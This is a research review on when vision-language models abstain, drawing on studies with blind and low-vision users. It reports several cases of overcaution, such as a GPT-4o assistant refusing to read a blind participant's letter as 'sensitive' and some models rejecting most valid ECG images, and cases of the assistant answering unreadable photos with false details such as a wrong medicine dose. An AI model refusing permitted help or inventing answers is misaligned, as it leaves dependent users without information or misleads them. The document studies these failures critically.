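In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people used an assistant built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. They made 551 diary entries, each with a photograph, and asked follow-up questions in about two-thirds of them. For the 549 answerable questions, the researchers judged 311 replies (56.6%) correct and 35 incomplete but free of errors. Another 122 (22.2%) contained false information. The assistant abstained on 59 questions (10.8%), and the rest got an irrelevant reply or none.

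All 59 abstentions were false by the definition used here, but many had little to do with missing evidence. The assistant declined 28 of the 156 questions that asked it to read text or graphics, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It refused to read personal details in one participant's letter but transcribed another's, including the salary. Better detection of missing evidence would not have prevented these safety refusals. When text was unreadable, the assistant tended to answer anyway.

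The errors were often hard to notice, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. One participant asked if a piece of cheese had blue mould and learned only from a nearby friend that it did. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the assistant, so the study can't show how much harm such errors do. Its participants were also experienced users, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. In *ADCanvas* (2026), a study of blind people who write audio descriptions for videos, only 4 of 68 answers to visual questions contained false information.

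Huh and colleagues found a similar problem with trust when they asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate long answers from experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Sighted raters who could see the photographs gave Gemini much lower marks for correctness. Blind raters found all three sources plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. In interviews, they said that expressions of uncertainty affected their trust, and they trusted Gemini's short answers partly because GPT-4V and the experts hedged more often. A developer who makes an assistant express uncertainty more often may therefore see its ratings fall.

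Users can sometimes check an answer without seeing. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they do this. One participant's app described an item as possibly an ice pop, but the packaging felt like a three-pack of corn on the cob. Others shake tins, compare several apps or ask a sighted person. Participants tended to avoid questions they couldn't check, such as whether a shirt has a stain. So c depends partly on whether the user can catch the error. An app that guesses "corn" may help someone holding the packet, but it should need much more confidence to answer a question about a stain or a dose.

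Users lose time checking an unreliable answer, though, even if it turns out to be right. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users who followed AI instructions for technical problems described testing each step, listening to the screen reader and going back to make sure nothing had broken. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make checking faster. Their system collects nine descriptions of an image, three from each of three models, and summarises where they agree and disagree. In a controlled study, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the system as with a single description, and 14 preferred to see the variations. Users see the doubtful information along with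 a reason to doubt it, so nobody has to choose a threshold for abstaining, but comparing descriptions won't expose a mistake that all the models share.

### Whether some people get fewer answers

Even a well-chosen threshold may work much better for some users than for others. Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that letting image and text classifiers abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups and reduce accuracy for some of them.

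Suppose a VLM reads 100 English labels and 100 Khmer ones, all legible, and gets 80 of the English labels and 60 of the Khmer ones right. With a single confidence threshold for both languages, it gives 70 right and 5 wrong answers about the English labels, but 24 right and 16 wrong answers about the Khmer ones. Accuracy on the answers given rises to 93% for English but stays at 60% for Khmer, so the gap grows from 20 points to 33. People with Khmer labels also get only 40 answers, while people with English labels get 75. Lowering the threshold for Khmer would give them more answers but would not make those answers more accurate, because the confidence score does not separate right answers from wrong ones in Khmer.

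Alharbi and colleagues heard complaints of this kind about older recognition tools. One participant spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, but the app could not recognise the item and suggested trying again. Others reported that apps failed on Korean or offered little support for Khmer. One app failed on an English translation of the Quran because Arabic was printed beside it. These were mostly failures of barcode and text recognition in 2023, and today's VLMs handle many more languages and products. Few studies seem to have measured whether they abstain unequally across groups. In the diary study, the assistant refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but described two others' appearance. With 20 participants, the study is too small to show whether such inconsistencies form a pattern.

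### Looking for more evidence before abstaining

When a model has a plausible answer but low confidence, a system can try to confirm the answer before it gives up. ReCoVERR, the method that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with follow-up questions:

1. If the VLM's confidence is below the threshold, a language model turns the question and the proposed answer into a statement.
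2. Another language model writes related questions about the image, and the VLM answers them.
3. The system keeps an answer as evidence if the VLM's confidence in it is at least 1 − r, where r is the acceptable risk.
4. It then checks relevance. The evidence counts if replacing it with its opposite would change the estimated probability of the statement by at least 0.2.
5. If the collected evidence makes the statement at least 90% probable, the system gives the original answer. If not, it asks more questions, up to ten rounds of ten, and then abstains.

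In one case, the VLM gave a low-confidence answer of "two" when asked how many colours of tile were on a floor. It then answered with much higher confidence that the tiles were red and white, which supports "two". In another, it guessed that a bus had the colours of the British flag, then reported with high confidence that the bus was yellow and blue, which contradicted its guess, so the system abstained.

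With LLaVA-1.5 and a risk limit of 20%, ReCoVERR raised coverage on A-OKVQA from 59.3% to 72.7%, while risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. These figures imply about nine more right answers and more than four more wrong ones per 100 questions. About a third of the recovered answers were therefore wrong, so the change is worthwhile only if c is below about 2. Some of the gain also came from letting risk rise closer to the limit, which a slightly lower threshold could also have done. With a limit of 10%, coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, but risk rose from 8.2% to 11.3%, exceeding the limit.

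Those models are now old, and the certified zooming method handles the risk limit more carefully. The ReCoVERR experiments also didn't test unanswerable questions. With such questions, confident replies about a tin's colour and shape could support a guess about its contents.

### Partial answers, new photographs and clarifying questions

An assistant that can't answer fully can still give the information it has. Participants in the diary study asked for this. One wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats", and another suggested wording that states the uncertainty and then gives the most probable answer.

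Both people and models already give partial answers while saying they can't fully answer. In the study by Huh and colleagues, 62% of the experts' responses to unanswerable questions contained an answer and 56% contained a statement that they couldn't answer, so at least 18% contained both. A typical mixed response says the color suggests a jar of pasta sauce but the text is not legible enough to identify the product. The automatic scoring counted these responses as abstentions, even though the user received a useful guess.

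Models are less good at separating the answerable parts of a question from the unanswerable ones. In MMOOC, 17 of the 18 models scored lower on open-ended questions with one unanswerable part than on either of the other two kinds of answerable question. The best score was 72 out of 100. The training experiments with KoNA's compound questions suggest that small models can improve at this quickly.

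If the photograph is the problem, asking for a better one can turn an abstention into a later answer. The request has to be specific enough for someone who can't see the photograph. One diary participant wanted the assistant to give directions until the target was centred. Others wanted it to mention that a receipt was upside down and explain how to turn it. GPT-4V made suggestions in 63% of its responses to unanswerable VizWiz questions and 35% of its responses to answerable ones. Experts made them in 27% of their responses to unanswerable questions. Blind raters found GPT-4V's frequent comments on image quality repetitive unless the comments explained why it couldn't answer. Huh and colleagues did not test whether the suggestions led to better photographs. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of maths tutoring, recommends that a system respond to a missing figure by asking for the figure or a description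 of it, but this recommendation is also untested.

A clarifying question is the better remedy when the photograph is fine but the request is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for the colour of "the cup" and the photograph shows two cups of different colours. If the model would name either cup's colour correctly 90% of the time but has to guess which cup the user means, it is right 45% of the time, assuming a misread colour never matches the other cup's. At c = 1, guessing loses 0.1 points on average, while asking first gains 0.8, minus any penalty for the extra turn. Describing both cups gains nearly as much without an extra turn, which may suit users who dislike repeated prompting.

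The model first has to notice that the request is ambiguous. Yan, Li and colleagues treat this as a separate ability in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They tested nine models on requests with missing objects, contradictory facts or ambiguous references, with no hint of the problem in the wording.

### Whether users can just ask again

Developers might argue that false abstention is harmless because the user can ask again, whereas a wrong answer may do lasting damage. This is partly true, since someone who gets no answer about a pill at least knows that the question is still open.

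But asking again may not help. Suppose users in the earlier example repeat each of the 32 questions on which the filter abstained, and the filter decides afresh each time with the same error rates. It would then release nearly 13 of the 16 answers it had wrongly withheld, almost 10 of them right and about 3 wrong. It would also release about 3 answers to unanswerable questions. At c = 1, the extra requests are worthwhile only if the user's effort for each amounts to less than a tenth of the value of a right answer. At c = 1.5 or more, repeating the questions brings no net benefit even if it takes no effort, because the harm from the added wrong answers at least cancels the benefit of the right ones. Most filters would not decide afresh anyway, since the same photograph and question tend to produce a similar score.

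A new photograph is more likely to change the outcome, but the user doesn't know which abstentions are false. If an assistant overlooks a legible date and tells a blind user to turn the bottle, the new photograph won't show the date.

Many users also won't try again. In the diary study, privacy filters and poor image quality often ended conversations after the first question. Participants avoided dictating questions in public, and one who started few conversations said other apps gave her more information with less prompting. Users can instead ask a sighted person, but that may mean showing a stranger or relative the letter or prescription they wanted to read in private.

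## Whether abstention carries over to new kinds of data

Users may send a system different images and questions from those its developers tuned it on. This distribution shift can take three forms. The images or the style of the questions may change, for instance when a system tuned on web photographs receives blurred pictures from phones. The share of unanswerable questions may change although each type of question stays the same, as might happen if a new camera app helped blind users aim the camera. Users may also ask questions that are unanswerable for a reason missing from the developers' examples, for instance when they ask a system tuned on dark photographs about the back of a bottle.

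These changes often occur together, but a change in the share of unanswerable questions only makes the threshold wrong and leaves the confidence score as informative as before. When questions are unanswerable for a new reason, the system may have no useful score.

### A new share of unanswerable questions

Suppose a system answers 90% of answerable questions, with an error rate of 5% among those answers. It also answers 30% of unanswerable questions, always wrongly. If a share s of all questions is unanswerable, its selective risk is

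[0.045(1 − s) + 0.3s] / [0.9(1 − s) + 0.3s].

The table shows this calculation per 100 questions. The two middle rows use the shares from the 2026 diary study of blind and low-vision users and from VizWiz.

| Unanswerable questions | Answers given | Wrong or unsupported answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.0 | 7.1 | 8.4% |
| 12.3% | 82.6 | 7.6 | 9.2% |
| 28.6% | 72.8 | 11.8 | 16.2% |
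| 40% | 66.0 | 14.7 | 22.3% |

The system's risk rises from 8.4% to 22.3% when the share of unanswerable questions rises from 10% to 40%, even though it treats each type of question exactly as before. A developer could keep a promise of at most 10% risk only while no more than one question in seven was unanswerable.

The developer can notice such a change without labelling anything, because the system abstains more often. It abstains on 10% of answerable and 70% of unanswerable questions, so if s is the share of unanswerable questions, its overall abstention rate is 0.1 + 0.6s. A rise in s from 10% to 40% raises that rate from 16% to 34%, and the developer can solve for s to recover the new share. But the rate would also reach 34% if the share stayed at 10% and unfamiliar images tripled the false abstentions, from 10% to 30% of answerable questions. A stricter threshold is the right response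 only if the share has risen, so the developer still needs a small labelled sample to tell the two cases apart.

Once the new share of unanswerable questions is known, correcting the score is simple. Suppose the system estimated a probability of u = 0.9 that a photograph supports an answer, when 10% of questions were unanswerable. Those are odds of 9 to 1, the same as for an average question. If 40% of questions are now unanswerable, the average odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and the estimate for this photograph should fall to 0.6. If the model reads such photographs correctly 95% of the time, its chance of being right falls from 0.855 to 0.57. When the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a right answer, the threshold for answering is 0.8, so the system should now abstain on this photograph, although it would have answered before.

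### Conformal guarantees after a shift

A conformal guarantee applies only when the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, and a change in the share of unanswerable questions breaks that assumption. If unanswerable questions get the worst scores and become four times as common, new questions will get bad scores more often than the calibration questions did. The system in the table, for example, gives wrong or unsupported answers to 7.1% of all questions at the old share, which is within a 10% limit, but to 14.7% at the new share.

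*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that input is in the new data than in the old. In the worked example, an unanswerable question gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and an answerable one 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. With 100 calibration questions, the ten unanswerable ones account for 40% of the calibration weight. The new question's own weight is then added at the worst end of the scores, and the cut-off is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the new total. The system doesn't know whether the new question is answerable, so the safe choice is to give it the larger weight, 4.

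The developer has to know the ratio, and the relation between inputs and right answers must stay the same. If the images have changed in less obvious ways, a common approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This needs new photographs but no labels for them. Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 questions in the example are equivalent to only 50 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't help when questions are unanswerable for a reason that never occurs in the calibration data, because there are no examples to give more weight to.

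*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) instead limits how much a shift can weaken the guarantee. The developer fixes weights in advance, for example giving recent examples more weight. The loss is then at most a weighted average of how much the distribution of the data would change if the new example swapped places with each calibration example. A simpler version of the argument covers the worked example. Only the share has moved, by 30 percentage points, so the probability of any event can have changed by at most 30 points. A 10% limit on wrong answers therefore becomes a 40% limit, which is correct but loose, since the actual figure was 14.7%. To compute the bound, the developer must know how far the data have moved, which is usually unknown.

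Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift and adjust the threshold as results come in. The system uses a working error rate α_t in place of the target α, and updates it after each question:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working rate by 0.009 and makes the system stricter, while a question without an error raises it by 0.001. One error thus cancels nine successes. Suppose an abstaining system uses this rule and declines every question while α_t is zero or below. Adding up the updates shows that the share of wrong answers over the first T questions is at most

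α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

If the working rate starts at 0.1, that is 11.1% after 1,000 questions, whatever the questions are.

However, the system needs feedback on whether each answer was wrong, which blind users often can't give. Counting lucky guesses as errors also requires someone to check the image. The error limit is an average over time, so many wrong answers in a row followed by a long run of refusals would satisfy it.

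The conformal tests on VLMs described earlier used calibration and test examples from the same collections, so they don't show how well any of these repairs would work on images from real users.

### Early tests on unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested abstention on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions about text. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and took the unfamiliar questions from five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. When 80% of its answers had to be right, it could answer 48% of the questions by abstaining whenever its own probability fell below a threshold. A calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first will be wrong, raised this to 56%. Including some unfamiliar data in the calibrator's training improved it,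 even when that data came from a different dataset than the test questions.

However, the calibrator was poor at recognising questions that the passage didn't answer. It had learned to estimate a rather than u, in the notation used for Chow's rule.

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues ran a similar test with images in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023). The familiar questions came from VQA v2 and the unfamiliar ones from AdVQA, a set of questions people wrote to make models fail. When only 10% of the questions were unfamiliar, a threshold on the model's softmax score gave less than 5% coverage at 1% risk. On familiar questions alone, the same kind of score gave up to 20.6% coverage.

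Dancette and colleagues' own method raised coverage on the mixture to 25.4%. It splits the training data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on all the others. Each model then answers the questions it hasn't seen, and its successes and failures become the training labels for the selection function. A model's record on its own training questions would be misleading, because it has partly memorised them. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, Dancette and colleagues found no further benefit from adding known unfamiliar data or features designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

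Both studies mainly measured how well answers were ranked, with thresholds chosen after the fact. A deployed system would do worse because a threshold set for a given risk on familiar data does not produce that risk on the mixture, as Dancette and colleagues note. The AdVQA questions were hard for the model but not deliberately unanswerable, so the test covers new questions but provides little evidence about new reasons to abstain.

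### Transfer tests of Rep2Act, Dr. No and TIDE

Three methods from earlier sections have since been tested on data they were not built from. The next table compares the results, in per cent. Higher is better for correct decisions and dual accuracy, and lower is better for mirages.

| Method and model | Test | Measure | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VAD-R, its own benchmark | Correct decisions | 56.7 | 86.3 |
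| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TUBench | Correct decisions | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | UNK-VQA | Correct decisions | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6 | MM-UPD, image doesn't fit question | Dual accuracy | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6 | MM-UPD, options don't fit question | Dual accuracy | 37.2 | 45.5 |
| Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6 | MM-UPD, correct option missing | Dual accuracy | 24.6 | 30.2 |
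| TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own held-out test | Mirages | 45.0 | 14.4 |
| TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | Mirages | 38.0 | 5.2 |

He and Chen conclude that Rep2Act "generalizes effectively" to TUBench and UNK-VQA, but their figures support a much weaker claim. Answering every TUBench question would be the correct decision 51.1% of the time, and abstaining on every UNK-VQA question would be correct 53.8% of the time. Rep2Act beats these policies by 5.7 and 1.6 percentage points. When it only had to classify questions as answerable or not, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on VAD-R to 54.2% on TUBench and 55.4% on UNK-VQA. Its AUROC fell from 93 to 57 and 58, where 50 is chance.

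The paper's more favourable comparison uses TUBench's own prompts and averages the F1 score for unanswerable questions over the benchmark's four parts. Rep2Act scored 53.3%, GPT-4o 52.2% and the untrained model 29.6%. But a system that abstained on every question would score about 65%, because it would identify every unanswerable question and about half of its abstentions would be correct. GPT-4o was more accurate than Rep2Act, at 66.7% against 64.9%.

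The effect of training also varied across TUBench's four parts. With these prompts, it raised accuracy on table questions from 55.3% to 71.8% but lowered accuracy on photographs, which most resemble the training data, from 71.4% to 68.2%. In the tables, a blank cell shows from the image alone that a question is unanswerable. Rep2Act may have learned something general about missing evidence that helps most on tables, or it may have reacted to the blank cells. The published results can't show which explanation is right.

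On the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, Rep2Act raised the model's accuracy from 18.7% to 28.2%. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25%, and always choosing "unanswerable" would give about 54%.

### Where Dr. No's features carried over

Hasanov and colleagues found Dr. No's features by altering questions from GQA, then applied the features to other benchmarks. The features detected unanswerable questions best when the options or the image didn't fit the question, and worst when the correct option was missing. Steering also fell furthest behind a simple threshold on token probability when the correct option was missing.

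A gap in the training examples doesn't explain this weakness, because 5,000 of the 20,000 altered GQA questions had lost their correct option. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features respond to a conflict between image, question and options, whereas a missing option leaves the image and question in agreement. The filtering may also have contributed by removing more of the missing-option questions. It dropped altered questions that the unsteered model failed to catch, and on MM-UPD that model caught missing options far less often than the other two problems.

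The pattern is less clear in Qwen3.5-2B, the second model tested. With a missing option, Dr. No raised the model's dual accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2%, within three points of the accuracy achieved by the best confidence threshold. With a mismatched image, it reached 50.7%, five points below the best threshold's accuracy. So the claim that these features carry over to mismatches but not to absent answers rests largely on one model.

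The transfer still required some tuning. The features stayed fixed, but the researchers chose the layer and steering strength separately for each benchmark, using validation examples of the same type. They used a strength of 5 at layer 24 for UNK-VQA and a strength of 2 at layer 16 for MM-UPD. Raising the strength to 5 at layer 16 cut average dual accuracy on MM-UPD from 44.4% to 38.9%, close to the unsteered model's 38.4%. A developer without labelled examples from the new setting could easily have lost nearly all of the gain.

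The same study also tested steering on text. Steering with features from unsolvable mathematics problems improved Qwen3.5-2B's results on three other sets of mathematical questions, raising the average harmonic mean from 71.1% to 77.6%. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, it did slightly worse with steering than without.

### TIDE on new images

The largest improvement came from TIDE. Ahmed and colleagues applied a trained model without further changes to 1,028 questions from MMStar, a benchmark of questions that people had confirmed require the image. They paired each question with its own image and with the three kinds of invalid image used in TIDE's training. Mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. Accuracy on the correct images barely changed (56.3% before, 56.7% after), and false abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%.

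This shows that abstention carries over to new images and questions, but it does not test new reasons to abstain. The result also comes from only one training run, with a seed that produced few false abstentions on TIDE's own test. The researchers did not test the more cautious runs on MMStar.

A second experiment removed one domain at a time from TIDE's training data and tested the model on that domain. The mirage rate averaged 9.0% over ten domains, close to the 8.5% of models trained on all ten and far below the 45.0% of the untrained model. But the models also declined more valid questions when the images were unfamiliar. The model trained without PathVQA's pathology questions declined 59.3% of the valid ones, and the model trained without MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions, declined 33.0%. Part of the low mirage rate therefore came from rejecting unfamiliar images in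 general.

Training barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about illusions and edited figures. Under the benchmark's official grading, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. Most of the questions can be answered, so the benchmark mainly tests whether training makes the model worse at answering them. However, 178 questions come without an image. The original model answered all of these, while the trained model declined 80, so training on black images partly carried over to missing ones. Some of the 178 can be answered from general knowledge, so the ideal number of abstentions is unclear.

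### Prompting on photographs, heart traces and galaxies

A prompt involves no training data that could fail to match the new images, so it might seem immune to distribution shift. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that it works well on ordinary photographs and badly on specialised ones. The detailed results below come from their 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*

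Six models had to sort photographs into ten everyday categories, such as cats and cars, and reply "unknown" when none applied. Of the 3,000 photographs, 1,200 belonged to no category. In a second task, the models had to label electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. In this task, 500 of the 1,500 images were random lines. The percentages in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

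| Model | Photographs: misfits rejected | Photographs: valid ones rejected | ECGs: random lines rejected | ECGs: valid ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

On photographs, the better models rejected nearly every mismatched image and almost no valid ones. On ECGs, the largest Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini also rejected most of the valid traces. The instruction allowed models to answer "unknown" for any signal they could not classify, so a model that can't read ECGs was arguably right to do so. But these models did poorly at judging whether the image contained the evidence, and success on photographs did not predict this.

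Abstention carried over even less well to images of galaxies. The models classified 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, which records how much volunteers agreed about each galaxy's shape. The models were less accurate on images with less agreement, as expected for ambiguous images. But letting them reject images improved accuracy only marginally, because they were no more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. With noisy photographs of everyday objects, the same kind of permission had made the remaining answers much more accurate.

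Wang and Nalisnick also propose a way to predict such a failure without labelled data. The model writes 20 captions for an image, another model turns the captions into vectors, and the score is 1 minus their average similarity. As the researchers added noise to ordinary photographs, the captions became more varied, and the images that a model rejected had more varied captions than those it accepted. For galaxies, the variety stayed about the same however much the volunteers disagreed. A developer could run this check on images of increasing difficulty from a new domain, and distrust prompted abstention there if the captions don't become more varied. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better on galaxies, but the same check can be used on them.

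### Why some transfers worked and others failed

The clearest success, TIDE on MMStar, involved new images but a familiar reason to abstain. The control experiments are consistent with this pattern. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images, written from 36 templates. It later declined about 60% of invalid images in the three domains whose questions resembled the templates, and at most 5% in the other seven. The model had learned to decline based on how the questions were worded. Transfer also depends on how subtle the mismatches are. A model trained on wrong images from the same domain, which are subtle mismatches, produced mirages for only 5.0% of wrong images from other domains, which are more obvious. With training on obvious mismatches and testing on subtle ones, 47.8% of responses were still mirages.

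Abstaining correctly also seems to require knowledge of the subject. A model can't detect that a spiral arm is too faint to see unless it can recognise spiral arms. This fits the results on galaxies and ECGs but doesn't explain Rep2Act's weakness on UNK-VQA, which consists of everyday photographs.

Differences between the benchmarks could account for much of the contrast between TIDE and Rep2Act. TIDE's developers built the MMStar test the same way as their training data, with black and swapped images. The test was also easier for the untrained model. If we count every response that wasn't a mirage as an abstention and weight valid and invalid images equally, the untrained model decided correctly about 81% of the time on MMStar, and the trained one about 96%. The untrained model in the Rep2Act study was right 53.3% of the time on TUBench. The 81% figure depends on the judge, however. A stricter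 judge, which also counted answers about the wrong image as mirages, put the untrained model's mirage rate at 79.0% instead of 38.0%, which would lower its correct decisions to about 60%.

Semantic entropy involves no training on VAD-R, yet its AUROC still fell from 69 on VAD-R to 54 on TUBench and 51 on UNK-VQA. It lost roughly four-fifths or more of its advantage over chance, much as Rep2Act did. So the questions in TUBench and UNK-VQA are probably harder for any method to classify, or their labels are less reliable. UNK-VQA is also suspect because even the probes that Kim and colleagues trained directly on its questions did little better than chance, though with an older model.

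The prompt also matters. Rep2Act made the correct decision on about 64% of all questions with TUBench's prompts, compared with 56.8% with its developers' prompts. Hard or mislabelled questions can't fully explain Rep2Act's errors, since GPT-4o scored 80.2% on TUBench's photographs, where Rep2Act scored 68.2%.

Two further experiments would help settle this. Researchers could train Rep2Act on part of UNK-VQA and test it on the rest. If it still did little better than chance, the problem would lie in the benchmark. If it did well, the earlier failure would have been a failure to transfer. Researchers could also test TIDE on VAD-R, where the photograph is the right one and lacks only a detail. TIDE's training contains no such cases.
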